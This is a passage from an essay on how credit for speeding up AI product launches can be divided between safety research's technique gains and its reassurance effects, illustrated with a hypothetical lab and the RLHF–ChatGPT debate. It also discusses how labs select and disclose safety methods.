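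When two paths strengthen each other, there is a further difficulty. Suppose Alder's safety team invents a training method that makes a coding agent better and also gives managers good evidence that the agent is safe. Imagine that someone could rerun the same year four times, with these invented results:

| What Alder gains from the research | How much sooner it launches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 months |
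| Better technique only | 1 month |
| More assurance only | 1 month |
| Both | 6 months |

With the better technique alone, the agent is finished much sooner, but the managers delay its launch by most of the time saved. With more assurance alone, the managers are willing to launch, but the agent isn't yet good enough to sell. Both together save six months, four more than the sum of their separate effects.

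Neither route alone accounts for those four months. If we count the technique first, the assurance seems to save five months and the technique one. If we count the assurance first, the figures swap. Averaging the two orders gives three months each, much as Gan did when dividing the danger of an AI race between two causes. The average is a convention for dividing the total, and no further fact about Alder would show that it was the right one.

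Removing either the technique or the assurance would eliminate five of the six months, so each seems to deserve credit for five. Christiano had complained in the RLHF discussion that Habryka's way of counting would make the causes of AI investment add up to far more than the total. Another participant replied with the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started a company without the other. Each was necessary for everything the company achieved, so their separate contributions add up to twice its total impact.

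The delays from removing each technique can also add up to less than the total time saved. Suppose RLHF alone would save Alder five months, imitating good answers alone would also save five, and using both saves six. Removing either one would delay Alder by only a month, although each would have saved five months on its own. Christiano's argument about substitutes has this form. RLHF could have been important to ChatGPT even if ChatGPT would have come out only slightly later without it.

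Reassurance and usefulness probably strengthened each other in ChatGPT's case. To gain users, it had to seem safe enough for OpenAI to release and be useful enough for people to want. So there may be no single answer to how much each route contributed to the speed-up. It still makes sense to ask how much later ChatGPT would have come out if it had been equally useful but less reassuring, though nobody has the evidence to answer.

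### What labs fund and what they publish

Labs add to the difficulty by choosing safety research with their products in mind. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption", and count RLHF's low tax as good news. Safety researchers have good reason to want methods that labs will adopt, since a method has to be used to protect anyone. But as a result, the safety methods that reach products tend to be those that also improve them, or at least do them little harm.

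Suppose Alder's safety team starts 20 projects. Ten would only reduce risk, and ten would also improve the model. Alder's released products use methods from two projects in the first group and eight in the second. Outsiders see ten methods in use, eight of which could have sped up a release by either route, compared with only half of the original projects.

The two methods that only reduce risk are the most useful to a researcher, because technique reuse would not explain a launch that depended on them. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 are an example. Labs have less commercial reason to pay for such safeguards, so these cases may stay uncommon unless safety frameworks or laws require the safeguards.

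Labs also choose what to disclose. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published model sizes, the amount of compute used in training and many comparisons. For ChatGPT, it wrote that it had used the same methods with slight differences in how it collected data, and it gave no comparison with a version trained without RLHF. People who argued about ChatGPT a few weeks later had to rely on a partial index of OpenAI's models, their own experience and one another's guesses to work out how the models differed.

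Selective disclosure matters more when most of the methods in use affect both safety and performance. If Alder's launch posts mention only the safety benefits of its eight mixed methods, its history will look like risk compensation, but if its engineers publish papers that report only the performance gains, the same history will look like technique reuse. Outsiders who count the public examples of each route would therefore be measuring what Alder chooses to publish.

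Even full disclosure would not show what the same lab would have done without the research. OpenAI could compare models trained with and without RLHF, but it could not repeat ChatGPT's launch without RLHF. Other labs are a poor comparison group because they could read the same papers and react to ChatGPT's success. By the time anyone wanted to measure RLHF's effects, the leading labs were all using it or something very similar.
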